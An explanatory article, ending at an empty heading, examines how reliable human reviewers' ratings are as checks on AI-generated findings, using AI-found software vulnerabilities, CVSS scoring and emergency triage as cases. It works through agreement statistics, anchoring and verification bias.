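# How reliable are the human judgments used to validate AI-generated findings?

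## How human ratings are used to check AI findings

Human validation of AI findings means having qualified people examine some of an AI system's findings and comparing their verdicts with the system's. Developers depend on it because AI systems now produce findings faster than people can examine them. In software security, AI systems search code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and rate the severity of each. In medicine, they advise people on how urgently they need care. Developers in both fields support these outputs by publishing an agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the AI's rating and the human's are the same or within a stated distance of each other. The usefulness of this rate depends on the quality of the human ratings.

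### One finding, from report to statistic

The AI company Anthropic runs a large public programme of this kind, using its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search begins. An AI agent receives a program and its source code on an isolated system, with an instruction that amounts to "please find a security vulnerability". It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If the test confirms the guess, the agent writes a report with a working demonstration and steps for reproducing the problem. Another agent then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would matter only in very unusual circumstances.

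Each remaining report is a candidate finding, which no person has yet checked. Claude rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rating is recorded before any outside review starts.

Most of the human work happens next. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The firm that receives a candidate reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real flaw and, if so, assigns its own severity rating. It then writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are responsible for fixing the software. Reproducing a problem takes time. When Claude found its first flaw in the Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues confirmed it again before the company reported it to Mozilla,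 Firefox's developer. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

Anthropic sends some reports straight to maintainers instead of through the firms, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for unchecked findings. It had sent 3,225 reports this way by November 2, 2026. A maintainer may also publish a severity rating, so one flaw can have three ratings, from Claude, the firm and the maintainer. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic commits to generally deferring to the maintainer when the two disagree.

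Anthropic calculates an agreement rate by comparing Claude's severity rating with the human reviewer's for every finding that has both, and counting the matches. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported an exact match in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. They used this figure to support findings that nobody had reviewed, writing that if the result held for the rest, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

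A month later Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made a similar projection from a different rate. Claude had by then rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Multiplying 6,202 by 0.624 gives about 3,870, which the company rounded to "nearly 3,900". The projection holds only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, but Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings for review. By November 2 the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the programme's 37,966 candidates, about one in six.

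### Whether a flaw is real, and how serious it is

A reviewer has to decide whether the flaw exists and then how much it matters, and the evidence for these two judgments differs greatly in quality.

A machine can sometimes prove that a flaw exists. Many of Claude's early findings were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors as the program runs. Anyone who feeds the same input to the same program should see the same error, so confirming it depends little on the reviewer's opinion. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier Claude model, and that all of them were real. Logic errors are harder to prove because, as Anthropic has pointed out, the program keeps working and there is no crash to look for.

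A crash shows that a bug is real, but experts still have to judge how severe it is. FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, numbers the slices that make up each video frame and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table means that no slice has been assigned yet. Claude noticed that an attacker could build a frame with so many slices that one of them really was number 65,535. FFmpeg would then mistake an empty position for a real neighbour, write outside its memory and crash. The flaw had been there for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues judged that it was not critical, because an attacker could write only a few stray bytes and would probably struggle to build a working attack from them. That judgment is a prediction about what a skilled attacker could do, and another expert could look at the same crash and think a working attack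 more likely.

Whether a vulnerability exists can itself be a matter of judgment. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) writes that a maintainer has to ask whether a reported problem is an ordinary bug with no security consequences, whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, and whether the flaw falls within the boundary the project undertakes to defend. Anthropic counts a finding as a "true positive" when a firm confirms the bug, even if the maintainer will probably never fix it for reasons like these. A firm and a maintainer can therefore agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether it has a vulnerability.

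### Scoring a vulnerability with CVSS

The usual scale for the severity of software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) tested version 3.1. In that version, the rater answers eight questions, known as base metrics, and the answers determine the score.

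| Base metric | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From where can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Must conditions outside the attacker's control hold? | Low, High |
| Privileges Required | What level of access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction | Must some other person take part? | None, Required |
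| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary? | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality | How badly does the attack expose information? | None, Low, High |
| Integrity | How badly can the attacker alter information? | None, Low, High |
| Availability | How badly does the attack disrupt the affected component? | None, Low, High |

A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and fixed cut-offs place the score in a severity band: none (0.0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10.0).

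For example, a website might let anyone post comments but fail to filter out code. An attacker posts a comment containing a hidden script, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Security specialists call this stored cross-site scripting. Seven of the answers might be Network, Low complexity, no privileges, Changed scope (the harm extends beyond the site to visitors' browsers), Low for confidentiality, Low for integrity and None for availability.

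On the remaining metric, User Interaction, one rater answers None because the attacker does not have to persuade anyone to do anything, while another answers Required because the attack has no effect until a victim visits the page. FIRST's worked examples support Required, but in a study by Wunder and colleagues, only 58% of the CVSS users who rated a flaw of this type chose it.

The formula shows how much hangs on that answer. Part of the score measures how easy the attack is, and it comes from multiplying a constant by one weight for each of the first four metrics:

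8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × (User Interaction)

The User Interaction weight is 0.62 for Required and 0.85 for None, so the product is 2.84 or 3.89, respectively. The three harm metrics contribute 2.73 in either case. The final score is the sum of these two parts, multiplied by 1.08 because scope is Changed, and rounded up to one decimal place. It is 6.1 for the rater who answered Required and 7.2 for the rater who answered None. The raters agree on seven of the eight answers, but the flaw is medium severity under one rater's score and high under the other's.

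FIRST has since released CVSS version 4.0, which drops Scope and refines User Interaction, as SC Magazine reported. Not every severity label comes with a CVSS score. Anthropic's public ledger of findings gives severities without the underlying metrics. Garrity criticised this omission in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* because outsiders cannot see which answers produced a rating, or whether the different raters used the same method.

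### Sorting patients with the Emergency Severity Index

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Most emergency departments in the United States, 94% by the count in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), do it with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. A nurse reaches a level by working through four decision points in order:

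- A: Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- B: Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? Any of these can justify level 2.
- C: How many different kinds of resource will the patient probably need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer them? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, and a scan adds another. Tablets and crutches do not count.
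- D: Are the vital signs outside the limits? For an adult, these are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

The decision points require both observation and prediction. At point B, the nurse estimates whether the patient is likely to get worse, and at point C, they predict what the doctors will want to order.

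Suppose a 60-year-old man comes in with constant abdominal pain that he rates 7 out of 10. He is alert, his heart rate is 94, and his breathing and oxygen are normal. He needs no lifesaving intervention. He will probably need blood tests and a CT scan, which count as two kinds of resource, and his vital signs are within the limits. He is therefore level 3, unless the nurse assigns him level 2 at point B.

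In its handbook, the Emergency Nurses Association leaves room for either choice. It tells nurses to consider level 2 for any pain rated 7 or higher, but not to assign it automatically, and to check the patient's report against what they observe. A patient with a painful limb injury but no damage to nerves or blood vessels can have ice and painkillers and wait, while one with renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, should be level 2. For abdominal pain, the choice between levels 2 and 3 may depend on vital signs, age and medical history, and nurses should also ask whether the pain is constant. So one nurse, thinking of the man's age and constant pain, picks level 2 and looks for a bed at once. A colleague sees normal vital signs and a patient who looks fairly comfortable, picks level 3 and sends him to the waiting room.

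### What an agreement rate leaves open

Reliability is how closely ratings of the same case agree, whether they come from several raters or from one rater at different times. If a dozen nurses saw the man with abdominal pain and split evenly between the two levels, their ratings would be unreliable, even if each nurse had been careful.

Accuracy is how often ratings match the reference standard, the answer treated as correct. Someone has to choose that standard, which can be the consensus of an expert panel, an official key such as FIRST's worked examples, or a later outcome. Suppose two nurses both put the man at level 3, and that evening a scan shows a blocked bowel that needed urgent treatment. The nurses agreed perfectly, but judged by the outcome, both rated him as less urgent than he was, an error known as under-triage. The choice of standard is just as open for software. Anthropic's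 89% measures Claude against reviewers the company hired, although its policy generally gives the maintainer the final decision on severity.

A blind rating is one that a person gives without seeing the AI's rating. Blinding guards against anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a person's judgment toward it. For example, a reviewer who sees that a flaw is already marked "high" may rate it high too, even if she would have rated it "medium" on her own. Her rating then counts as a match, even though the AI's rating influenced it.

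Three questions need answers before an agreement rate can support findings that nobody has checked. The first is whether experts agree with each other. If two competent reviewers would often disagree about the same flaw, a match between the AI and one of them is weak evidence about that flaw. The second is whether agreement implies correctness, since the AI and the reviewer may share a mistake, or may match often simply because most cases fall in the same band. The third is whether the human rating was independent of the AI's. Anthropic's glossary places Claude's rating before the outside review but does not specify whether the reviewers see it. In May 2026 the company described their task as to "re-assess" severity, which at least suggests that they had seen a rating.

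## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

### Exact agreement and agreement within one level

Suppose an AI and a human reviewer rate the same 100 vulnerabilities. The table below shows invented results, with the AI's ratings in the rows and the reviewer's in the columns.

| AI's rating | Reviewer: low | Reviewer: medium | Reviewer: high | Reviewer: critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
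| Low | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 9 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| High | 2 | 9 | 27 | 2 | 40 |
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The ratings match in the diagonal cells, which hold 8 + 18 + 27 + 8 = 61 findings, so exact agreement is 61%. The ratings are one band apart for another 35 findings, so agreement within one level is 96%.

On a four-level scale, 96% agreement within one level is less impressive than it sounds. Two ratings can combine in 16 ways, and in 10 of them the bands are identical or adjacent, so raters who picked bands at random would land within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. An AI could call every flaw "high" without reading any code and still be within one level of this reviewer on 80 of the 100 findings, all but the 20 she rated low. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to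 Estimating Interrater Reliability*, writes that on a scale from 1 to 4 it would be surprising to see a rate below 90% by this measure. Yet a difference of one level can matter; in triage, it can decide whether a patient gets a bed or has to wait.

An agreement rate that counts ratings within one point of each other also depends on what the AI's rating is compared with. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems judge scientific figures. An AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two individual people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. An average varies much less than one person's rating, so the higher rate doesn't show that the AI judges figures better than people do. The study itself warns against comparing the two rates.

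### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach if their ratings had nothing to do with each other. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented table, the AI rates 10% of findings low and the reviewer rates 20% low. If the ratings were unrelated, both would rate the same finding low in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. The same multiplication gives 9% for medium, 16% for high and 2% for critical, so chance agreement is 29%. Observed agreement is 61%, so kappa is (0.61 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 0.45. This means the raters achieved 32 of the 71 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

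Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between low and critical the same as one between high and critical. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

If the penalty is the number of bands between the ratings, the table's average penalty is 0.44, against 1.02 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.57. If the penalty is the square of that number, the average is 0.56, against 1.74 by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.68. The same 100 findings can have a kappa of 0.45, 0.57 or 0.68 depending on the weights, so a published value means little unless the developer also states them. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, ran simulations and concluded that weighted kappa was the right statistic for ordered scales. They put the minimum number of cases at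 20 to 100, depending on how many levels the scale has.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all the raters' pooled ratings. It can handle many raters, ordered scales and cases that some raters skipped, although each case needs at least two ratings. This suits a programme where several firms each see only some of the findings. For the invented table, the basic version of alpha is 0.45, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

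All of these statistics measure reliability, and a reliable rater can be consistently wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI models as judges of which of two chatbot answers was better. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdicts when asked again. But it favoured answers in one position on the page. When every answer appeared once in each position, its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions.

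### When most cases fall in one band

Suppose a reviewer rates 90 of 100 flaws high, and an AI rates all 100 high. The AI agrees with her 90% of the time without distinguishing any flaw from any other. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

A skewed mix of cases can produce a low kappa even when the raters are not so mindless. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990, and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with invented sets of 100 cases in which two raters answer yes or no:

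| Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The raters with the highest raw agreement have the lowest kappa. When nearly every answer is yes, two raters will often both say yes regardless of the item, so chance agreement is high. Their agreement can then exceed chance by only a small margin, and a few disagreements eliminate most of it.

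This happens with real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ratings of two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the agreed cases split almost evenly between yes and no, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

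The low kappa reflected a real weakness that raw agreement did not show. The purpose of the examination was to find dogs that should not breed, and the specialists had agreed on only one. Kowalska and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each answer, doubling the number of cases where both specialists gave it and dividing by the total number of times the two specialists gave it. Agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". However, the kappa depended on so few cases that its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

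Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a different measure, the B-statistic, which stays closer to raw agreement when the cases are skewed. In the last row of their table it is 0.895, even though the two raters never agreed on a "no". Reporting each category separately is more informative. In the invented vulnerability table, overall agreement is 61%, but the reviewer confirmed only 8 of the AI's 20 critical ratings. A maintainer deciding whether to stop other work to handle a "critical" report needs the second figure.

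Recent AI studies show how far percent agreement and kappa can diverge. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people read records of failed AI runs and decided which of 17 kinds of error each contained. They agreed on 86.8% of these yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. These figures imply chance agreement of about 75%, as one would expect if most kinds of error were absent from most runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests AI extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions. Its ratings of how well the summaries were written matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because almost all the ratings were the same. For the number of citations, which varied much more, weighted kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91, depending on the weights.

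*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) deals with the problem by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. This works only if the figures cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices 84.9% of the time on one benchmark, with a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to an even mix of verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), which they say raises chance agreement. An even mix lowers chance agreement, to 33% for three equally common verdicts, whereas their two figures would require chance agreement of about 69%. A likelier reason for the gap is that their match rate leaves out the cases people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

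### The ceiling set by human error

When an AI and a human disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which takes further checking. Developers often count the disagreement as the AI's mistake. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and an AI each decided which permissions a software agent needed for 60 tasks, and they differed on 20. A second review found the person wrong in 10 of these cases and the AI wrong in 8, and left 2 undecided. The person and the AI also gave sensitivity ratings of low, medium or high, and the person was right in 17 of the 24 disagreements about those ratings.

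Human error also limits how often even a perfect AI can agree with a reviewer. An AI that is always right agrees with her only when she is right too, so the agreement rate equals her accuracy. If she chooses the correct band 80% of the time, the AI will agree with her 80% of the time.

An imperfect AI that is right with probability m can match her in two ways. Both can be right, with probability m × r, or both can be wrong and happen to choose the same wrong band. If their errors are unrelated,

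agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r) / 3

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, an AI that is right 90% of the time agrees with her about 73% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees about 65% of the time. Agreement can't exceed 80%, however accurate the AI is. If a developer reports much higher agreement with similarly accurate reviewers, the AI and the reviewers are probably making the same errors, or the reviewers' ratings depended on the AI's.

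*TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The paper estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, based on 197 clips that one listener checked. A model that scored much higher than 97.1% would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, too low to raise that concern yet.

#### Estimating how often reviewers are right

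Usually r is unknown, but one can estimate it from how often two reviewers agree. Replacing m with r in the formula gives their expected agreement rate, r² + (1 − r)² / 3, which is 65% when r is 0.8. Setting this expression equal to the observed agreement rate and solving for r gives the estimate.

*TripScore* (2025) does this with ratings from 203 professional travel planners, who looked at pairs of itineraries and chose the first, the second or neither. Two planners rating the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time. Because there are three possible answers, the formula divides by 2 instead of 3, which gives an r of about 84%. The automatic scoring method being tested agreed with the planners 60.29% of the time, for an estimated accuracy of 69%. As a check, the study used the same r to predict how often all three planners who rated a pair would agree. The prediction was 59.4% and the actual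 figure was 59.0%.

That is a good fit, but the check cannot detect a mistake that all the planners share. If they all overrate busy itineraries, for example, the calculation treats their shared preference as the right answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a more cautious result. It assumes only that one person is at least as likely to be right when another person is right as when that other person is wrong. Average human accuracy then cannot exceed roughly the square root of the rate at which people agree. Reviewers who agree 65% of the time can be right at most about 81% of the time, and shared mistakes could make the true figure much lower.

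The same arithmetic can be used to test Anthropic's 89% exact agreement. If the errors of the firms' reviewers were independent of Claude's, the reviewers must have been right at least 89% of the time. Two such reviewers, rating the same flaws without consulting each other, should agree about 80% of the time. If they agreed much less, the 89% would need another explanation. Luck is unlikely to be the explanation, because if the true rate were 80%, only about one in a thousand samples of 198 would show 89%.

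#### Why an AI can agree with people more than they agree with each other

An AI can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat the human agreement rate as the most an AI could achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this by simulating two people who labelled cases with some randomness and training a simple model on their labels. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. They also cite an earlier review that found the same pattern in 20 real systems. This can happen because both people make random mistakes, while a consistent AI does not. If each person gives the right answer 80% of the time, two people agree on 65% of cases, while a person and a consistent AI can agree on up to 80%.

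*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) concludes that replacing its AI judge with a fifth person would not make its measurements more reliable. Four people labelled 168 images without seeing the AI's scores, so nothing suggests they copied them. Pairs of people agreed at an average weighted kappa of 0.53. The AI agreed with individual people at 0.53 to 0.58, and with their majority verdict, which cancels out some individual errors, at 0.73.

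#### Testing the assumptions

The ceiling does not depend on errors being evenly spread across the severity scale. They probably are not, because a reviewer who misjudges a high-severity flaw is more likely to call it medium than low. In the extreme case, the AI and the reviewer always choose the same wrong band when both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are otherwise unrelated, they then agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of findings, which is slightly more than the 65% for evenly spread errors but still well short of 80%.

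Whether the AI and the reviewer make their mistakes independently matters far more. In an invented set of 100 findings, the reviewer gets 80 right. The AI gets the same 80 right, makes the same mistake as her on 15 of the others, and gets the remaining 5 right. They agree on 95% of the findings, although she is right on only 80% and the AI on 85%. This could happen with CVSS. Many users answer the User Interaction question for stored cross-site scripting differently from FIRST's worked examples, and an AI that learned from public scores might do the same.

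Agreement can also understate an AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues proved that it does if, when the human is wrong, the AI is more likely to be right than to repeat the human's error. They tested this by asking ten online workers which shape was most common in each of 100 images of scattered shapes. On the images where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%, so the condition held. But people miscount shapes through carelessness or haste, and the models were trained on generated images. An AI trained on experts' past judgments has more opportunity to acquire the experts' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some answers known to be correct and checking the condition directly.

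They also use their results to identify AI systems that outperform people. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, they calculated that the average annotator was right at most 90.4% of the time, while a model agreed with the annotators' combined answers 91.9% of the time. This is possible because combining five people's answers removes many individual errors, so the combined answer can be more accurate than any one annotator. When each finding has only one reviewer, that reviewer's errors remain, and agreement above the reviewer's own accuracy is suspect.

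Another AI may not be an independent check either. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and AI models labelled the outcomes of research questions in astronomy. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies agreed at 0.60, giving the same label in 67 of 90 cases. These numbers are consistent with the models having understood the task better than the people did, but also with the models having learned the same misconceptions. With human agreement that low, some questions may not have had a correct label. The ceiling calculation assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for a flaw on the border between medium and high.

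### Ratings that reviewers adopt from the AI

If a reviewer sees the AI's rating first, she may simply adopt it. Suppose reviewers do this in a share a of cases, where agreement is certain. In the remaining cases they judge for themselves and agree with the AI with probability p. Then

observed agreement = a + (1 − a) × p

An observed rate of 89% fits reviewers who never copy the AI and agree with it 89% of the time. It also fits reviewers who would agree only 80% of the time on their own but copy in 45% of cases. If they would agree 60% of the time on their own, the share copied is (0.89 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 73%. Any independent agreement rate up to 89% is possible, each with a different share of copying. A larger sample would make the 89% estimate more precise but would not show how much of the agreement came from copying.

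Kappa does not correct for copying. It subtracts only the agreement that the raters' overall frequencies would produce by chance, so a developer who switches from raw agreement to kappa still counts every copied rating as genuine agreement. If the AI and the reviewers use the four bands equally often, and copying is equally common in each band, copying raises kappa by the same rule as raw agreement, to a + (1 − a) × κ, where a is the share of ratings copied and κ is the value without copying.

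Much of the copying at a 73% rate would change nothing, because reviewers would have agreed with the AI anyway, so the rate may be less implausible for paid professionals than it sounds. Among 100 findings, reviewers with p = 0.60 would have disagreed with the AI on 40, and they would have to change their minds on 29 of those to reach 89% agreement. If they defer only when they would otherwise have disagreed, perhaps because they feel unsure in those cases, the share copied falls from 73% to 29%. Anchoring can also change a reviewer's judgment on a close call without the reviewer noticing.

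Seeing the AI's rating can also alert a reviewer to something she missed. Her final rating may then be more accurate, but it can no longer independently confirm the AI's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people shown a machine's score before forming their own view often approve it. Estimating p requires ratings from reviewers who have not seen the AI's.

### Findings that nobody checks

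An agreement rate describes only the findings that reviewers checked. In an invented example, an AI reports 1,000 flaws and rates 200 critical and 800 medium. Reviewers check 150 of the critical findings and agree with 135 (90%), but check only 50 of the medium ones and agree with 30 (60%). The developer can truthfully report agreement on 165 of 200 reviewed findings, or 82.5%. But if the checked findings are typical of others with the same rating, reviewers would agree with about 180 of the critical findings and 480 of the medium ones, or 66% of all 1,000.

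Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test for a disease, such as a biopsy, mainly to people whose first test was positive. Evaluating the first test using only the people who had the definitive test will therefore give a distorted answer. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a common correction, developed by the statisticians Begg and Greenes. It uses the proportion of people with the disease among those who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the rest have it. It does this separately for people with positive and negative first results, similarly to how the 66% above came from treating critical and medium findings separately.

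The correction works only if the checked cases are typical of others with the same result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this fails when doctors also consider other information about the patient when choosing whom to check. The same problem would arise in software if a developer sent out the best-documented reports first. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 confirmed findings applied one rate to high and critical findings together. Using a separate rate for each severity level would remove the bias from reviewing the most severe findings first, but not any bias from choosing clearer reports within a level.

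There is a more serious gap when nobody checks what the AI did *not* report. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a cancer scan:

- The scan looks abnormal for 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50.
- The scan looks normal for 400 people. Only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

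Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans were ill, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans was ill, which suggests another 50 cases among all 400 people with normal scans. On these estimates, the scan detected 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%.

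Without the 40 biopsies on people with normal scans, the doctors would have known that two-thirds of the abnormal scans they followed up were correct, but not how many cancers the scan had missed. Similarly, a programme that reviews only the flaws an AI reports in code can estimate how many of those reports are correct, but not how many flaws the AI missed. A health service that followed up only the people an AI sent to hospital would never see those the AI had wrongly told to stay at home.

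Checking a few unreported cases is of limited help because the resulting estimate depends heavily on a handful of misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two ill people among the 40 instead of five would raise estimated sensitivity to 77%, and finding only one would raise it to 87%. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had received the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

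Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found the bias, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

A small sample leaves a lot of room for error, even when it contains no missed cases. If none of the 40 sampled people with normal scans had been ill, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%. But a random sample of 40 could contain no cases even if nearly 30 of the 400 people were ill, and the scan's true sensitivity would then be only about 70%.

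## How far experts agree on the severity of a software vulnerability

Evidence on how often experts agree about severity comes from experiments where many people score the same flaws and from public databases where two organisations have scored the same flaw.

### One flaw, many raters

Wunder and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment. They asked experienced CVSS users which metrics cause disagreement, and chose to focus on three of the eight: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. In the winter of 2020–21 they recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant read short descriptions of four security problems, from a set of eight, and rated each problem on every metric. The reference standard came from FIRST's worked examples.

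| Flaw | Metric | Reference answer | Share who gave it | Chance that two users agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF attacks the Chrome browser | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% | 58% |
| Malicious PDF attacks Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% | 52% |
| Banking app fails to check that it has reached the real server | Attack Vector | Network | about 60% | about 45% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% | 64% |
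| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% | 51% |

The last column adds up the squared shares of each answer, which for the Chrome flaw gives 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

The two PDF flaws show why careful people disagree. In both cases, the file usually reaches the victim over the internet. FIRST's guidance, which is spread over two documents, still treats them differently because Chrome itself receives the file from the network, while Acrobat opens a file already on the computer. In reflected cross-site scripting, the victim has to click a link in which the attacker has hidden code. The victim's part is less obvious in the stored version, where opening the page is enough.

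Ratings of Scope were worse. For each of the five flaws that Wunder and colleagues analysed, about 60% of participants answered Unchanged and 40% Changed. The reference answer was Changed for the two scripting flaws and Unchanged for the other three. Since the split was the same whichever answer was correct, the answers gave almost no information about the flaw. One participant likened asking 10 people for their opinion to 10 coin tosses.

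These results come from hard questions, chosen because experts had complained about them, and agreement may be higher on the other five metrics. Participants also had only a short description to work from, without the code. Time may have mattered less than expected, since they reported that an assessment at work takes a median of five minutes. But they rarely score alone at work. An average of ten people take part in an assessment, and 55% of participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores. An organisation's published score may therefore be more consistent than one person's survey answer.

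Two of the eight problems, a server that reveals its software version and a cookie that lacks a protective setting, were not strictly vulnerabilities. Both might help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, so they should score zero under CVSS rules. Fewer than one in ten participants gave either problem a zero. One participant thought the calculated score was too high and chose Physical as the attack vector only to lower it. When people choose metrics to fit a severity they have already decided on, the published metrics no longer explain the rating.

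### How one answer moves a flaw from high to critical

One flaw in the survey was an SQL injection vulnerability in a Cisco management tool. Someone who logs in with an administrator's password can send commands through the tool's web page to its database, then read, change or delete data without permission. Two raters might agree on seven answers about this flaw: Network, Low complexity, High privileges, no user interaction, and High for all three kinds of harm.

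They differ on Scope. One reasons that the web page and the database belong to the same product and administrator, so the harm stays inside one security boundary. The other reasons that the flaw is in the web page but the harm is to the database, which has its own access controls.

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 1.23 | 2.29 |
| Harm | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Sum | 7.11 | 8.33 |
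| Multiplier | none | 1.08 |
| Score, rounded up | 7.2 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |

Most of the increase comes from the first row. Needing an administrator's password lowers the CVSS score less when Scope is Changed than when it is Unchanged. The reference answer is Unchanged, but about 40% of participants chose Changed.

Some disagreements about a metric change the score but not the severity band. The Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 if the attack vector is Local and 8.8 if it is Network, and both scores are in the high band. Two raters can therefore disagree about metrics more often than about bands, depending on how close a flaw's score is to a cut-off.

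### The same person, nine months later

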